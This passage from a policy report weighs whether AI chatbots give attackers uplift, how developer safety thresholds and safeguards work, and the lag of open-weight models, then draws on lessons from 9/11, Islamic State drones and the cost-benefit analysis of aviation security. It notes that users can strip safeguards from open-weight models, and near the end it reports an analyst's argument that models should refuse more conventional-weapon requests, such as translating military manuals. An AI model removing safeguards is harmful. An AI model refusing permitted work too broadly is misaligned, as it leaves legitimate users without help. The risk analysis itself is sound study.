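GAO concedes that "the information wasn't new". Critics of such tests can fairly ask what an attacker gains from a chatbot that repeats what is in libraries and on websites. If the attacker gains nothing, the chatbot provides no uplift, even if its answer looks alarming.

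GAO replied that the chatbots turned scattered information into workable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. Speed could help an attacker avoid detection. Suppose a plot takes three months of research and three of preparation, and the police have a 10 per cent chance of discovering it each month. The plot then has a 53 per cent chance of going undetected for all six months (0.9 to the power of 6). If AI cuts the research to a day, that chance rises to about 73 per cent. The real gain is probably smaller, since police are more likely to notice someone buying materials than someone reading.

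Faster planning could also keep some people from giving up. But GAO had no comparison team working to the same deadline with only a search engine, so the time saved is GAO's judgement rather than a measurement.

Trials with an internet-only group address the objection directly, because both groups can look up whatever is public. Amazon's study mostly supports the sceptics, since in three of the four areas it did not confirm that AI made beginners' attack plans meaningfully better than an ordinary search did. But in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as people with only internet search. The results may differ because the tasks did. A search engine is good for finding a known fact but much less useful for working out why an experiment failed or which method suits the case.

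The objection is therefore strong for simple attacks, where public instructions are plentiful and people have used them for decades. It is weaker for biology, where the hard part is applying the information.

### From test results to safeguards

The largest AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set thresholds for when test results should lead to extra precautions. A threshold usually describes an ability, a level of harm, or both. The table paraphrases Amazon's threshold as Gupta and colleagues interpret it, and those of OpenAI and xAI from their 2025 frameworks.

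| Developer | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Amazon | The model gives expert-level instruction that goes materially beyond public tools and would let a non-specialist reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon |
| OpenAI | The model gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating a known biological or chemical threat |
| xAI | There is a foreseeable and non-trivial risk of more than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure |

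Small differences in how companies word the comparison can change the answer. Amazon compares its model with other public tools, while OpenAI compares its model with what people had in 2021. If public tools include other companies' AI, each new model may look only slightly better than what is already available. Five releases that each raised an attacker's chance of success by 20 per cent would together multiply it by about 2.5, even though no single release looked alarming. A fixed starting date avoids this problem, but it can hold a company responsible for help that an attacker could easily get elsewhere.

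Developers also have to decide what to do when the evidence is unclear. After the Cambridge result, a company that adds safeguards only if a trial proves uplift would have added none, while a company that adds them unless a trial rules out a doubling would have had to add them. Since most trials are small and inconclusive, this choice may matter more than the wording of the threshold.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international panel of experts, notes that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a stricter safety level that year, partly because an internal trial suggested that the model helped beginners plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Zhang and colleagues describe such trials as extremely small, with eight to ten participants.

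The extra safeguards include classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, account monitoring, and tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic told GAO that it uses several layers because it assumes any single protection can fail. This approach is sound for a model that only its developer runs, but it does little for open-weight models, whose users can remove the safeguards.

### Thresholds without probabilities

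A risk threshold needs a probability as well as a level of harm. If one reader takes a "non-trivial" risk of 100 deaths to mean a yearly chance of 1 in 10, and another takes it to mean 1 in 10,000, the first will tolerate up to a thousand times as much expected harm as the second.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria. Every company scored below 25 per cent for stating a limit on acceptable risk in terms of both probability and severity. Many of the thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition.

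Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that matched its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so the difficulty of the standard does not fully explain the low scores. The standard was still demanding, because the researchers took it from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades of accidents to learn from. They also applied it to published documents, which may not match what companies do in private.

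Leaving probabilities out is defensible, because they are open to the same criticism of false precision as risk models. Testing an ability, such as helping a novice complete a laboratory task, is easier than estimating a probability.

A company that releases a model has accepted some level of risk, whether or not it states that level. If it gives even a rough range, outsiders can see how it weighs the danger and notice if it later relaxes its standards. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had already weakened their commitments without a clear explanation.

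Vague wording also makes California's SB 53 harder to enforce. The law requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. It is much harder to show that a company broke a promise to keep risk "acceptable" than a promise to withhold a model after a specific test result, so the law gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague.

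## What does the airliner case imply for drones and AI?

The airliner case suggests four questions about any technology that attackers might use: what is their main obstacle, what would remove it, what trace would that leave, and who would see the trace? These questions summarize the warning method that American intelligence agencies had but did not apply to hijacking. Al-Qaeda's main obstacle was finding people who were willing to die and could fly a large jet. Flight training removed that obstacle and left enrolment and visa records, which flight schools and immigration officers could see.

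The questions are easy to answer for 2001 because everyone now knows which attack to ask about. Armed drones are a harder test because the early plots looked quite different from what followed.

### The Islamic State's drones

Armed groups took an interest in drones long before the Islamic State killed anyone with one. Hezbollah flew a reconnaissance drone over northern Israel in November 2004. Pakistani forces said they had found an unmanned aircraft at a suspected al-Qaeda hideout in 2005, and a photograph of it is on the cover of Rassler's *Remotely Piloted Innovation* (2016), a study from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center.

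In September 2011 the FBI arrested Rezwan Ferdaus, an American physics graduate who planned to fly large remote-controlled model planes full of explosives into the Pentagon and the Capitol. The explosives came from FBI agents posing as members of al-Qaeda. A court sentenced him to 17 years in prison.

These cases showed that violent people wanted drones, but they were a poor guide to how drones were later used. An official who drew up indicators from the Ferdaus plot would have looked for a lone man with a model plane and a famous target. The Islamic State instead bought ordinary camera drones in bulk and used them over its own front lines. The 1998 reports about aircraft attacks had similarly identified the general method but were wrong about who would use it and how.

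In October 2016, Kurdish forces in Iraq brought down a small drone and took it back to their base to inspect it. A bomb hidden inside killed two soldiers. Rassler, al-`Ubaydi and Mironova (2017) explain in *The Islamic State's Drone Documents* that nobody had carried out this type of attack before, so the drone seemed an unlikely place for a bomb.

Within months the group was dropping small munitions from the air. By spring 2017 it was making 60 to more than 100 such attacks a month across Iraq and Syria, according to *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler 2018). General Raymond Thomas, who led US Special Operations Command, recalled a 24-hour period in which about 70 drones flew and the Iraqi advance nearly stopped. The Americans controlled the airspace above the drones, but the only available response was small-arms fire.

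Rassler thinks the campaign looked more sudden than it was, since the group had probably been planning it for at least a year. The planners also used simple technology, combining good consumer products with cheap additions, so an analyst watching for advanced weapons could easily have overlooked their work.

The four questions would have helped somewhat. One constraint on earlier groups was getting aircraft that were cheap enough to lose and that a barely trained person could fly accurately. Consumer quadcopters removed that constraint, but attackers still needed something to drop. Stratfor's *When Drones Attack*, a consultancy's commentary on Rassler's study, names munitions as the limiting factor for such attacks. Ferdaus had to rely on undercover agents for his explosives, whereas the Islamic State had an army's weapons and central workshops, so the same consumer product was far more useful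 to the group than to a lone plotter.

The trace was a pattern of purchases. The group obtained drones and parts from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries, partly through firms that two Bangladeshi brothers had set up. If a group bought 320 drones in equal numbers from 16 sellers, each seller would get an order for 20, which a hobby shop might place. Only someone who combined the orders could see that one group was buying 320.

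Anyone watching the brothers closely would still have missed part of the supply. A weapons-tracking organisation traced nine captured drones to purchases from entirely different firms. Rassler recommends mapping these supply networks, tracing more captured equipment and trying to stop deliveries of selected goods to war zones. All three measures would combine evidence that sellers, shippers and soldiers hold separately.

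But the drones killed relatively few people, and reported sightings had fallen to seven a month by September 2017, when the group was losing its territory. Missing the warnings harmed the soldiers under the drones, but a forecast of thousands of deaths would have been badly wrong. Drone technology has since changed, and Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage (2025) argue in *On the Horizon* that developments in the war in Ukraine are making it easier for non-state actors to use drones in large numbers, at higher speeds and over longer distances. The spring 2017 campaign is therefore a weak guide to the most harm drones could do.

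### The same questions about AI

AI has such varied uses that the binding constraint it might remove depends on the type of attack. For a biological attack, the hardest part has usually been practical skill. For a bombing, it may be getting materials without attracting the police, and for a cyberattack meant to kill, it may be understanding the physical equipment. An analyst therefore has to choose a type of attack before answering the first question, and so faces the old problem of deciding which few dangers to watch for.

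In biology, AI would probably help attackers most by working out why an experiment failed. Kempkey and colleagues cite a 2024 warning from the Center for a New American Security that this ability could speed up non-state actors' work on biological agents. Someone getting this help would have to keep returning with new results, leaving a long series of related conversations, probably alongside equipment purchases. That record would be much stronger evidence of such work than a single alarming question.

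A student with a failing experiment would leave much the same trail, just as most people at American flight schools were only learning to fly. One advantage of purchases as an indicator is that a supplier can notice a strange order no matter which AI model, if any, the buyer consulted.

AI can also make a plot harder to detect by reducing the need for outside help. Al-Qaeda's pilots had to deal with instructors, who could have reported them. Suppose a plot requires help from four outsiders, and each contact has a 15 per cent chance of alerting the police. The plot then has a 52 per cent chance of going unnoticed (0.85 to the power of 4). If an AI model can replace two of the four, the chance rises to 72 per cent, even if its advice is no better than theirs.

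### How far the analogy holds

| | Airliners, 2001 | Quadcopters, 2016–17 | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the technology supplied | Transport and destructive power | Transport | Advice, and much of the work in a cyberattack |
| What attackers still needed | Pilots willing to die | Munitions and workshops | Usually materials, practical skill and people to act |
| Main trace | Flight training | Bulk purchases | Conversations and purchases |
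| Who could see it | Flight schools, immigration officers | Sellers, shippers, banks | AI companies and suppliers |

Airliners, drones and AI, like many other inventions, are civilian technologies that people have used, or could use, to cause harm. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* traces modern terrorism partly to dynamite, the telegraph and faster printing presses in the nineteenth century. A civilian origin mainly means that the technology will be widely available and most of its users will be harmless, which makes suspicious use harder to spot.

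Warnings about AI have been scattered too. Broekaert and Clarke note that analysts have written about its misuse by non-state actors since at least 2018. But the comparison with the airliner case is limited, because AI companies and government institutes now routinely test for some of these dangers, whereas the Counterterrorist Center had not studied aircraft as weapons before the attacks. In 2026, an official can consult benchmarks and trials on whether a model can help with biology, even if their results conflict.

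The closest parallel is in assumptions about attackers. A September 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center describes senior Bush officials as so preoccupied with states such as Iraq that they discounted al-Qaeda. AI companies may similarly be discounting conventional attacks. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that they should treat these as about as important as CBRN attacks, and hire terrorism experts to do so. The record supports this on frequency, since most plotters who consulted chatbots had guns, knives or ordinary bombs in mind. The argument is weaker on severity, because a biological attack could kill far more people than a truck bomb. But a company that tests only for the deadliest attacks will miss most of those its product is likely to be involved in.

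Sean Lawson, who writes about technology and security, draws the opposite lesson from the same history. In a review of the 9/11 Commission's report, released just before the 25th anniversary of the September 11 attacks, the House Intelligence Committee warned of "black swan" risks from AI. Lawson (2026), in *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?*, replies that frightening stories about technology helped distract the United States from Islamist terrorism in the late 1990s, and that officials are repeating the mistake.

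Good evidence supports Lawson. Many American terrorism exercises of the late 1990s simulated chemical or biological attacks, while al-Qaeda was preparing to use aircraft. But the airliner scenario was itself a frightening story about technology, and many sensible people thought it far-fetched. The history is a good argument against focusing on only one kind of danger, but it gives little reason to ignore a particular danger because it sounds dramatic.

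The cases differ most in what does the damage. A hijacked Boeing 767 already had the mass, speed and fuel, so the attackers needed no bomb. A quadcopter could carry a munition, but the attackers had to supply it. An AI model usually provides neither a weapon nor a way to deliver one, and its user still has to turn advice into something that can kill. This is a strong reason to expect most AI-assisted plots to fail at the same physical steps as earlier plots did.

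Cyberattacks are a partial exception, because a model can carry out much of the attack itself and the danger would come from the equipment it disrupts. A chemical plant, like an airliner, already contains the destructive power, but the attackers would still have to get past its safety systems and operators.

The other main difference, which makes AI more worrying, is that it can help with many steps of an attack and many kinds of attack. Flight training removed one constraint for one kind of attack, and quadcopters did much the same. A general-purpose model can help a little with research, planning, software and troubleshooting, and small gains at successive steps multiply. Because the attacks it can help with may have little in common, there may be no equivalent of flight schools to watch or cockpit doors to strengthen.

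The sceptics argue, as does the Combating Terrorism Center article, that terrorists prefer tools that are cheap, accessible, reliable and adaptable. The drone case fits this view, because the Islamic State succeeded with consumer products. But chatbots are also cheap, accessible and adaptable. They clearly fall short only on reliability, and AI models are becoming more reliable.

Any comparison with September 2001 also starts from a scenario that came true. Officials at the time could have listed dozens of others that never happened, and the comparison leaves those out. The airliner case therefore shows that a dismissed scenario can come true, but not how often this happens.

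### Who could see the signs

Someone who sees a warning sign has to recognise it and tell a person who can act. Staff at Zacarias Moussaoui's flight school did both when they found his wish to fly a 747 odd enough to call the FBI, which started the Minneapolis investigation.

AI companies can see more than a flight school could because they can search what their users ask, but they know less about who is asking. An instructor spends hours with a student and can judge whether the student's story makes sense, while an AI company may have only an email address and a payment card. AI companies also have far more customers, so even a very accurate filter will produce many false alarms. An alarm is useful only if it reaches someone who can investigate. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account months before the shooting but did not tell the police.

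Evidence can also arrive years late. Antonia Juelich studied Boko Haram's AI units and interviewed former members in summer 2025 and early 2026. They told her the group had begun using AI years earlier, she writes in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026). The tools they described were well out of date by the time her findings came out.

When someone runs an open-weight model privately, no company sees the conversation. The main limit is hardware, because the largest open-weight models need far more memory than an ordinary computer has. Most people would have to rent servers or use a smaller, weaker model. A rental company has a record of the customer but may not know what the customer is doing with the machine.

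How much this matters depends on how good open-weight models are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures their lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind by this measure. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

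Estimates of the gap in hacking are mostly longer. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the research group Epoch AI puts it at six to seven months, and caution that some of the scores rest on only a few tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 narrow hacking tasks and found that two leading open-weight models matched closed ones released four and five months earlier. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three simulated networks.

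| Source | What it measures | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | About 3 months (best American model: about 6) |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Hacking, combined index | 6–7 months |
| AISI, estimate for July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 in most of 2025 |
| AISI, December 2026 | Hacking, three simulated networks | About 5 months, from the closed model's release in June to the open weights in November |

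AISI treats the gap as advance notice of when an ability will be available without the protections a closed model's developer can apply. The gap that matters for this is the one on the day the weights are released, because nobody can recall them afterwards. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on that day, and Raschka's figure rose to 93 only because another 29 days passed. For the other major releases he lists, the gap at launch ranged from 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B to 175 for Ergo.

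Two to six months is not much time for testing. If researchers began a trial like the one in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on the day a closed model came out, an open-weight model with similar scores might well be available before they published their results. Developers have somewhat more notice than the public, because they can test their models before release.

None of these indexes measures how much a model helps with laboratory biology, where a gap in general ability could matter more or less than it does in hacking. They are better evidence of how long companies can monitor the most capable models than of when a particular attack will become possible.

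### The Belfer Center's pre-mortem

The nearest present-day counterpart to the early airliner scenarios is *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published on 15 October 2026. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, wrote it with colleagues including Juelich. In a pre-mortem, people assume that a disaster has already happened and work out what led to it.

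Casper and his colleagues examine how specific mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might contribute to an attack, from a model's development onwards. They outline two hypothetical scenarios and make nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack using AI may occur. Their approach resembles Richard Clarke's 1998 exercise with the hijacked Learjet, which was useful mainly because it exposed a decision nobody was ready to make.

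The predictions improve on most of the earlier warnings. Brian Jenkins described a suicide hijacking in 1989, but he did not say what would have proved him wrong.

In the paper, a major event is a terrorist incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack that hurt nobody could therefore qualify. Casper said in a Harvard Gazette interview that these figures come from recent AI laws (Pazzanese, 2026, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*).

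He told Pazzanese that two things about such an event can be predicted. One is the likely kind of harm, since companies and government institutes are mainly concerned about biological, chemical and cyber risks. If someone used a chatbot to help plan a truck bombing that killed 60 people, that would be evidence against this prediction. The nine predictions concern only cyber, biological and chemical attacks, so the first major attack to involve AI could be a conventional one that leaves all nine untested.

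The other forecast is that a very large attack will probably involve either an open-weight model or a leading closed model with poor safeguards. This would be wrong if the attackers used a well-safeguarded closed model. But any model that helped with a massacre will look poorly safeguarded afterwards, so the forecast can be tested fairly only if someone defines "poorly safeguarded" beforehand, for example by a score on a published test. Investigators would also need to find out which model the attackers used, and a private copy of an open-weight model may leave little evidence.

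There can be only one first attack, so even a clear result would settle little. Suppose Casper gives this forecast a 90 per cent chance and a sceptic gives it 50 per cent. The result would favour Casper by less than two to one (0.9 / 0.5) if the forecast came true, and the sceptic by five to one (0.5 / 0.1) if it failed. If no such attack happens, the forecast will not be tested.

The evidence would also have to establish that AI enabled the attack, and a chat log alone is not enough. If "AI-enabled" is defined loosely, almost any large attack may soon qualify.

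Casper hopes the work will help prevent a first attack or, failing that, lead to a better-informed discussion that prevents a second or third. The second aim is more realistic than it may sound, because governments had already made many of their largest decisions about 9/11 when the 9/11 Commission reported in July 2004, almost three years after the attacks.

An explanation prepared in advance can also mislead people if the attack turns out to be different. According to the Combating Terrorism Center article, the anthrax letters of 2001 greatly influenced a Bush war cabinet that was already worried about Iraq. The FBI eventually blamed an American government scientist.

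## How much should be done about an attack that is unlikely but possible?

A defence against an unlikely attack is worth having if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. A cheap defence against a terrible attack can meet that test even when the chance of an attack is well below 1 per cent a year. The decision is harder when nobody knows the probability, or when the loss might be too large to recover from, and people have proposed very different rules for such cases.

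### The one percent doctrine

In November 2001 George Tenet briefed Vice President Dick Cheney on a meeting between bin Laden and Pakistani nuclear scientists, held a few weeks before the September 11 attacks. Cheney replied that even a 1 per cent chance that such scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon called for the same response as "a certainty". The journalist Ron Suskind reported the remark in a 2006 book and read out the passage in a PBS NewsHour interview, *The One Percent Doctrine*. The passage describes Cheney's doctrine as separating analysis from action.

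Cheney assumed that a nuclear attack would be so bad that waiting for good evidence is more dangerous than acting on poor evidence. This is partly right, because evidence about secret plots is usually incomplete, and ABC News' *Cheney's One Percent Doctrine* points out that even odds below 1 per cent can sometimes justify action.

Treating an unlikely attack as certain makes the response too large. A 1 per cent chance of losing $50 billion is an expected loss of $500 million. A government that treats the loss as certain could justify spending a hundred times as much. If it faced 20 such threats, it could spend $1 trillion to avoid an expected loss of $10 billion.

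Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) objects that nearly anything has a 1 per cent chance of happening, and that the Bush administration did not treat every such threat as a certainty. Officials still had to choose which threats to act on, and the doctrine let them ignore analysis they disliked. The doctrine also gives no guidance when the response is itself dangerous. If a 1 per cent chance of a terrorist bomb counts as a certainty, so should a 1 per cent chance that a war to prevent it will end in disaster.

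A defender could reply that Cheney was talking only about nuclear weapons. Many people think his approach is the only way to deal with unlikely disasters, according to the London Review of Books' *Worst-Case Scenarios*. Read narrowly, the doctrine is a good rule for investigations, since a 1 per cent chance that al-Qaeda is getting a nuclear bomb justifies a very expensive effort to find out whether it is. But it is a bad rule for irreversible actions such as invasions, because an investigation may soon show that the real chance is close to zero.

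### Break-even probability

Cost-benefit analysis keeps the probability in the calculation. Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, subtract the cost of a security measure from the loss it should avert:

net benefit = annual chance of attack × loss × share of risk removed − annual cost

Since nobody knows the chance of an attack, they work out how high it would have to be for the measure to pay for itself:

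break-even chance = annual cost / (loss × share of risk removed)

Suppose a measure costs $100 million a year and halves the risk of an attack that would cost $50 billion. It saves an average of $25 billion for each attack that would otherwise occur, so it breaks even if the chance of an attack without it is 0.4 per cent a year ($100 million / $25 billion), or one attack in 250 years. Officials who disagree about whether the chance is 1 per cent or 5 per cent a year can still agree to buy it, because both figures are above 0.4 per cent.

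The method assumes that a government should be risk-neutral, which means treating a 1 per cent chance of losing $50 billion like a certain loss of $500 million. Stewart and Mueller justify this by arguing that governments can absorb losses that would ruin a person or a small firm.

Critics can fairly object that the share of risk removed is often a guess. Estimates of how often airport checkpoints would stop a hijacking plot range from 15 to 85 per cent. A defence that protects only one target also brings less benefit if attackers switch to another. Stewart and Mueller reply that many terrorists are less intelligent and adaptable than analysts assume, and that one can vary the guesses to see whether the answer changes. Varying the guesses works when the answer stays the same, and otherwise it at least shows which guess matters most.

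### When the loss has no clear upper limit

The break-even chance falls as the possible loss rises. For the same $100 million measure, it is 0.4 per cent if the attack would cost $50 billion, 0.04 per cent at $500 billion and 0.0004 per cent at $50 trillion. An analyst can therefore justify almost any measure by assuming a large enough loss.

The answer depends mainly on how quickly losses become less likely as they get larger. In the invented example below, a $50 billion loss has a 1 per cent chance each year. The columns show the expected annual loss if each tenfold increase in size makes a loss 20, 10 or 5 times less likely.

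| Size of loss | 20 times less likely | 10 times less likely | 5 times less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| $500 billion | $250 million | $500 million | $1 billion |
| $5 trillion | $125 million | $500 million | $2 billion |
| $50 trillion | $63 million | $500 million | $4 billion |
| Total | $0.9 billion | $2 billion | $7.5 billion |

In the first column, the total never exceeds $1 billion, however many rows the analyst adds. In the last column, the largest loss always accounts for more than half of the total, so the total depends on where the analyst stops. Clauset and Woodard estimate that a tenfold deadlier terrorist attack is about 25 times rarer, which would put past attacks in the safer group. But their estimate is based mostly on attacks with bombs and guns, and an epidemic can keep spreading after the attack is over.

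Those who favour precaution add that some losses are ruinous, in that a society could not recover from them. A country with a 1 per cent chance of ruin every year has a 37 per cent chance of surviving a century (0.99 to the power of 100), and the money it saved in the good years would be no use after ruin. This is a good argument against risk-neutrality for the worst attacks. Stewart and Mueller put the total cost of the September 11 attacks at up to $200 billion, which the United States could absorb. Their premise that the country can absorb the loss would not hold for an engineered pandemic that killed a large part of the population.

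Precaution can support opposite policies. Banning a biological technology might prevent a catastrophic attack, but it might also delay the vaccine for a natural pandemic. Defenders of precaution can reply that it should apply only to dangers with a credible mechanism, and should favour measures that don't create dangers of their own. But deciding whether a mechanism is credible requires a judgement about probability, so precaution still depends on estimating probability. It is a reason to spend more than the expected loss on preventing a few dangers.

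### Neglecting the probability

In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein warns that frightened people often stop thinking about probability at all. He cites experiments involving electric shocks and arsenic in which people paid remarkably little attention to small probabilities. In one such experiment, people would pay about the same to avoid a painful but harmless shock whether the chance of getting it was 1 per cent or 100 per cent. Cheney recommended a similar approach as policy, in which the government would respond to a small chance of a catastrophic attack as if it were certain.

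*Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2003) argues that terrorists exploit people's neglect of probability, because a few attacks can produce fear far out of proportion to the risk. Governments then respond with rules that may be unjustified or even harmful. Sunstein wants institutions that can resist policies based on groundless fear.

One objection is that even groundless fear does damage, since people may stop travelling or spending money. Sunstein accepts this and concludes that governments should reduce even unjustified fear if the benefits exceed the costs. This is reasonable, but it makes it easier for officials to defend an ineffective measure by saying that it reassures people. They should have to show that it does, and that honest information would not reassure them more cheaply.

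Another objection is that officials before September 2001 made the opposite mistake, neglecting the suicide-hijacking scenario even though the possible loss was enormous. Sunstein recognises this danger too, and writes in *Worst-Case Scenarios* that people are far more likely to protect themselves when reminded of cases in which things went wrong. A vivid scenario can therefore correct neglect or cause panic, and even a rough estimate of the probability helps to tell which is happening.

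### Reinforced cockpit doors

After the September 11 attacks, the FAA required airlines to fit reinforced cockpit doors to more than 6,000 aircraft by April 2003. Each door typically cost $30,000 to $50,000 to buy and install. The United States also expanded its force of air marshals, armed officers who travel on some flights, from 33 to several thousand. *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures* (Stewart and Mueller, 2008) compared the two measures.

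| | Reinforced doors | Air marshals |
|---|---|---|
| Annual cost | $40 million | $900 million |
| Assumed reduction in risk | 16.67% | 1.67% |
| Lives saved per year | 50 | 5 |
| Cost per life saved | $800,000 | $180 million |

American regulators usually accept a cost of $1 million to $10 million per life saved, so by that standard the doors are easily worth their cost, but the marshals are not. However, Stewart and Mueller assumed the reductions in risk rather than measuring them. They supposed that security before boarding would prevent half of all attacks, then split the other half equally between doors, marshals, and resistance by passengers and crew. They then divided the marshals' share by ten because marshals are on no more than about a tenth of flights.

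They also assumed that without the new security, an attack like that of 11 September would happen every ten years. If such an attack happened only once a century, the doors would cost $8 million per life saved and the marshals $1.8 billion. The marshals cost 225 times as much per life saved as the doors at either rate, so the comparison is much more reliable than the dollar figures.

The best argument for air marshals is that they may deter hijackers on every flight, since nobody knows which flights have marshals on board. This argument is hard to test. The Cato Institute's *Are We Safe Enough?* reports that in 2017 the GAO criticised the Transportation Security Administration, which runs American airport security, for being unable to evaluate how far its measures deter attacks.

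Stewart and Mueller estimated in a 2013 paper that air marshals would pay for themselves only if there were more than two attempts a year at an attack costing $50 billion. They rounded the marshals' effect on the risk up from 0.6 to 1 per cent, and without the rounding it would take about four attempts a year. A secondary barrier, a light gate that protects the cockpit while the main door is open, would pay for itself if the chance of an attempt were 0.5 per cent a year.

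The FAA (2023) made its own calculation when it required these barriers on new airliners. It divided their total cost over about 50 years, $236.5 million, by the $35.7 billion that one attack would cost, and called the result, 0.66 per cent, an annual probability. A member of the public objected that the FAA should have used the annual cost of $20.3 million, which gives 0.057 per cent. The FAA rejected the correction, but the objector was right, because an annual probability must be calculated from an annual cost.

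The FAA also assumed that the barriers would stop every attack, which makes the break-even chance too low. Stewart and Mueller estimated that existing security would already stop 93 of every 100 attempts and that the barriers would stop only about five more. With the FAA's annual cost, that estimate gives a break-even chance of about 1.1 per cent a year, 20 times as high as under the FAA's assumption.

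None of these calculations included the danger that a locked door could keep out a pilot. On 24 March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner waited until the captain had left the cockpit, locked the door and flew the plane into the French Alps. The captain could not break down the door, which regulators had strengthened to keep out hijackers. All 144 passengers and six crew died, according to *Organisation of the Safety Investigation*, a summary by the BEA, France's air accident investigators.

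In its full report, BEA found that the people who wrote the rules had not fully considered a threat from inside the cockpit. It discussed several new designs, including fingerprint access for the crew, but recommended none because it still considered hijackers the greater danger. European regulators advised airlines to keep two crew members in the cockpit at all times. BEA thought this would make suicide harder but not impossible, since pilots had deliberately crashed planes with another pilot beside them.

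The Germanwings crash weakens the case for the doors but doesn't overturn it. Suppose locked doors contributed to one crash every ten years that killed 150 people, or 15 deaths a year. On Stewart and Mueller's assumptions, the doors would still save a net 35 lives a year, at about $1.1 million each. But if hijackers would otherwise cause a disaster only once a century, the doors would prevent five deaths a year and contribute to 15. They would save lives on balance only if such hijackings would otherwise happen more than about once every 33 years. This calculation probably overstates the harm from the doors, because the co-pilot might have succeeded without the lock.

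Less extreme failures also happen. AIN's *Will Secondary Doors Be a Flying Jail Cell?* (2025) reports that in February 2024 a Lufthansa captain could not get back into the cockpit while the first officer was unconscious for about ten minutes. The first officer recovered and let the captain in.

### The costs of overreaction after 2001

Stewart and Mueller calculated in 2008 that the $300 billion the US government had spent on homeland security since 2001 came to between $64 million and $600 million per life saved. At $10 million per life, the same money could have saved 30,000 people from other dangers.

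This test is probably too strict, because it counts only deaths. In their 2013 paper, the same researchers valued the lives lost on 11 September at about $20 billion, out of a total loss of up to $200 billion. If the total loss from such an attack is ten times the loss from deaths alone, a reasonable limit might be $100 million per life saved. The low end of their range would then pass the test, but the air marshals would still fail it.

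Fear also led people to take other risks. Sunstein and Zeckhauser, in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, give the example of people who drive instead of flying, although driving is more dangerous. In 2005, air marshals killed an unarmed and apparently deranged passenger at a Florida airport. By 2008, air marshals had made 59 arrests, none for terrorism.

The largest costs came from the wars, including the invasion of Iraq in 2003. In the preface to Clarke and Broekaert's book, the former FBI agent Ali Soufan writes that the invasion and the harsh interrogation of prisoners served bin Laden's ends more than America's. He notes that al-Qaeda had about 400 men under arms in 2001, while American intelligence now estimates 15,000 to 28,000. Given these figures, it is hard to argue that such an expensive response was necessary because it destroyed the movement. Civil wars and weak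 governments also helped al-Qaeda grow, so the figures do not prove that the American response caused the growth.

Cheap measures with a known price and a specific purpose, such as cockpit doors, worked out better in this period than open-ended ones. An invasion has no known price or limited purpose, so a government that starts one because of an unlikely threat may be accepting a larger risk than the one it wants to remove.

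### Measures that help in many scenarios

Governments can avoid much of the argument about probability by choosing measures that help in several kinds of disaster. The stair lighting and drills at the World Trade Center, for example, would have helped people escape an ordinary fire.

Disease surveillance works in a similar way. Doctors report unusual illnesses, laboratories identify the cause, and some cities test sewage for traces of infection. An early warning gives health officials more time to isolate patients and distribute medicine, whether the outbreak began naturally, in a laboratory accident or in an attack.

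Suppose a surveillance system costs $100 million a year and reduces the harm from outbreaks by 10 per cent. If natural epidemics cause an expected $1.2 billion of harm a year, the system saves $120 million and pays for itself even if nobody attempts a biological attack. If the system worked only against attacks, the expected harm from attacks would have to be at least $1 billion a year to justify the same cost.

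Screening synthetic DNA orders is more specialised. Companies that make DNA to order compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. This screening applies whether the customer got advice from a chatbot, a colleague or a textbook, and it can also catch a careless order from a legitimate laboratory. But it does nothing about bombs or biological work that needs no ordered DNA, and it works best when every supplier takes part.

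Even so, screening could be worth a lot. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, experts thought compulsory screening and safeguards on AI models would together cut the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths from 1.5 to 0.4 per cent. At the $11.8 million per life that the FAA used for its cockpit barriers, preventing 100,000 deaths is worth about $1.2 trillion, so a reduction of 1.1 percentage points would be worth about $13 billion a year. The experts may well have been wrong, and the value per life is an American figure applied to the whole world. Even if the experts overestimated the benefit a hundredfold, though, the two measures would still be worth $130 million a year.

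### Does attention to CBRN leave conventional attacks neglected?

AI companies have to make similar choices about which attacks to guard against. In a September 2026 Breaking Defense article, the defence analyst Ryan Brobst urged them to take conventional attacks as seriously as CBRN ones. He also wants models to refuse more requests about conventional weapons, such as help with translating military manuals, and companies to work with the police to find suspicious accounts even when the users have not broken any rules.

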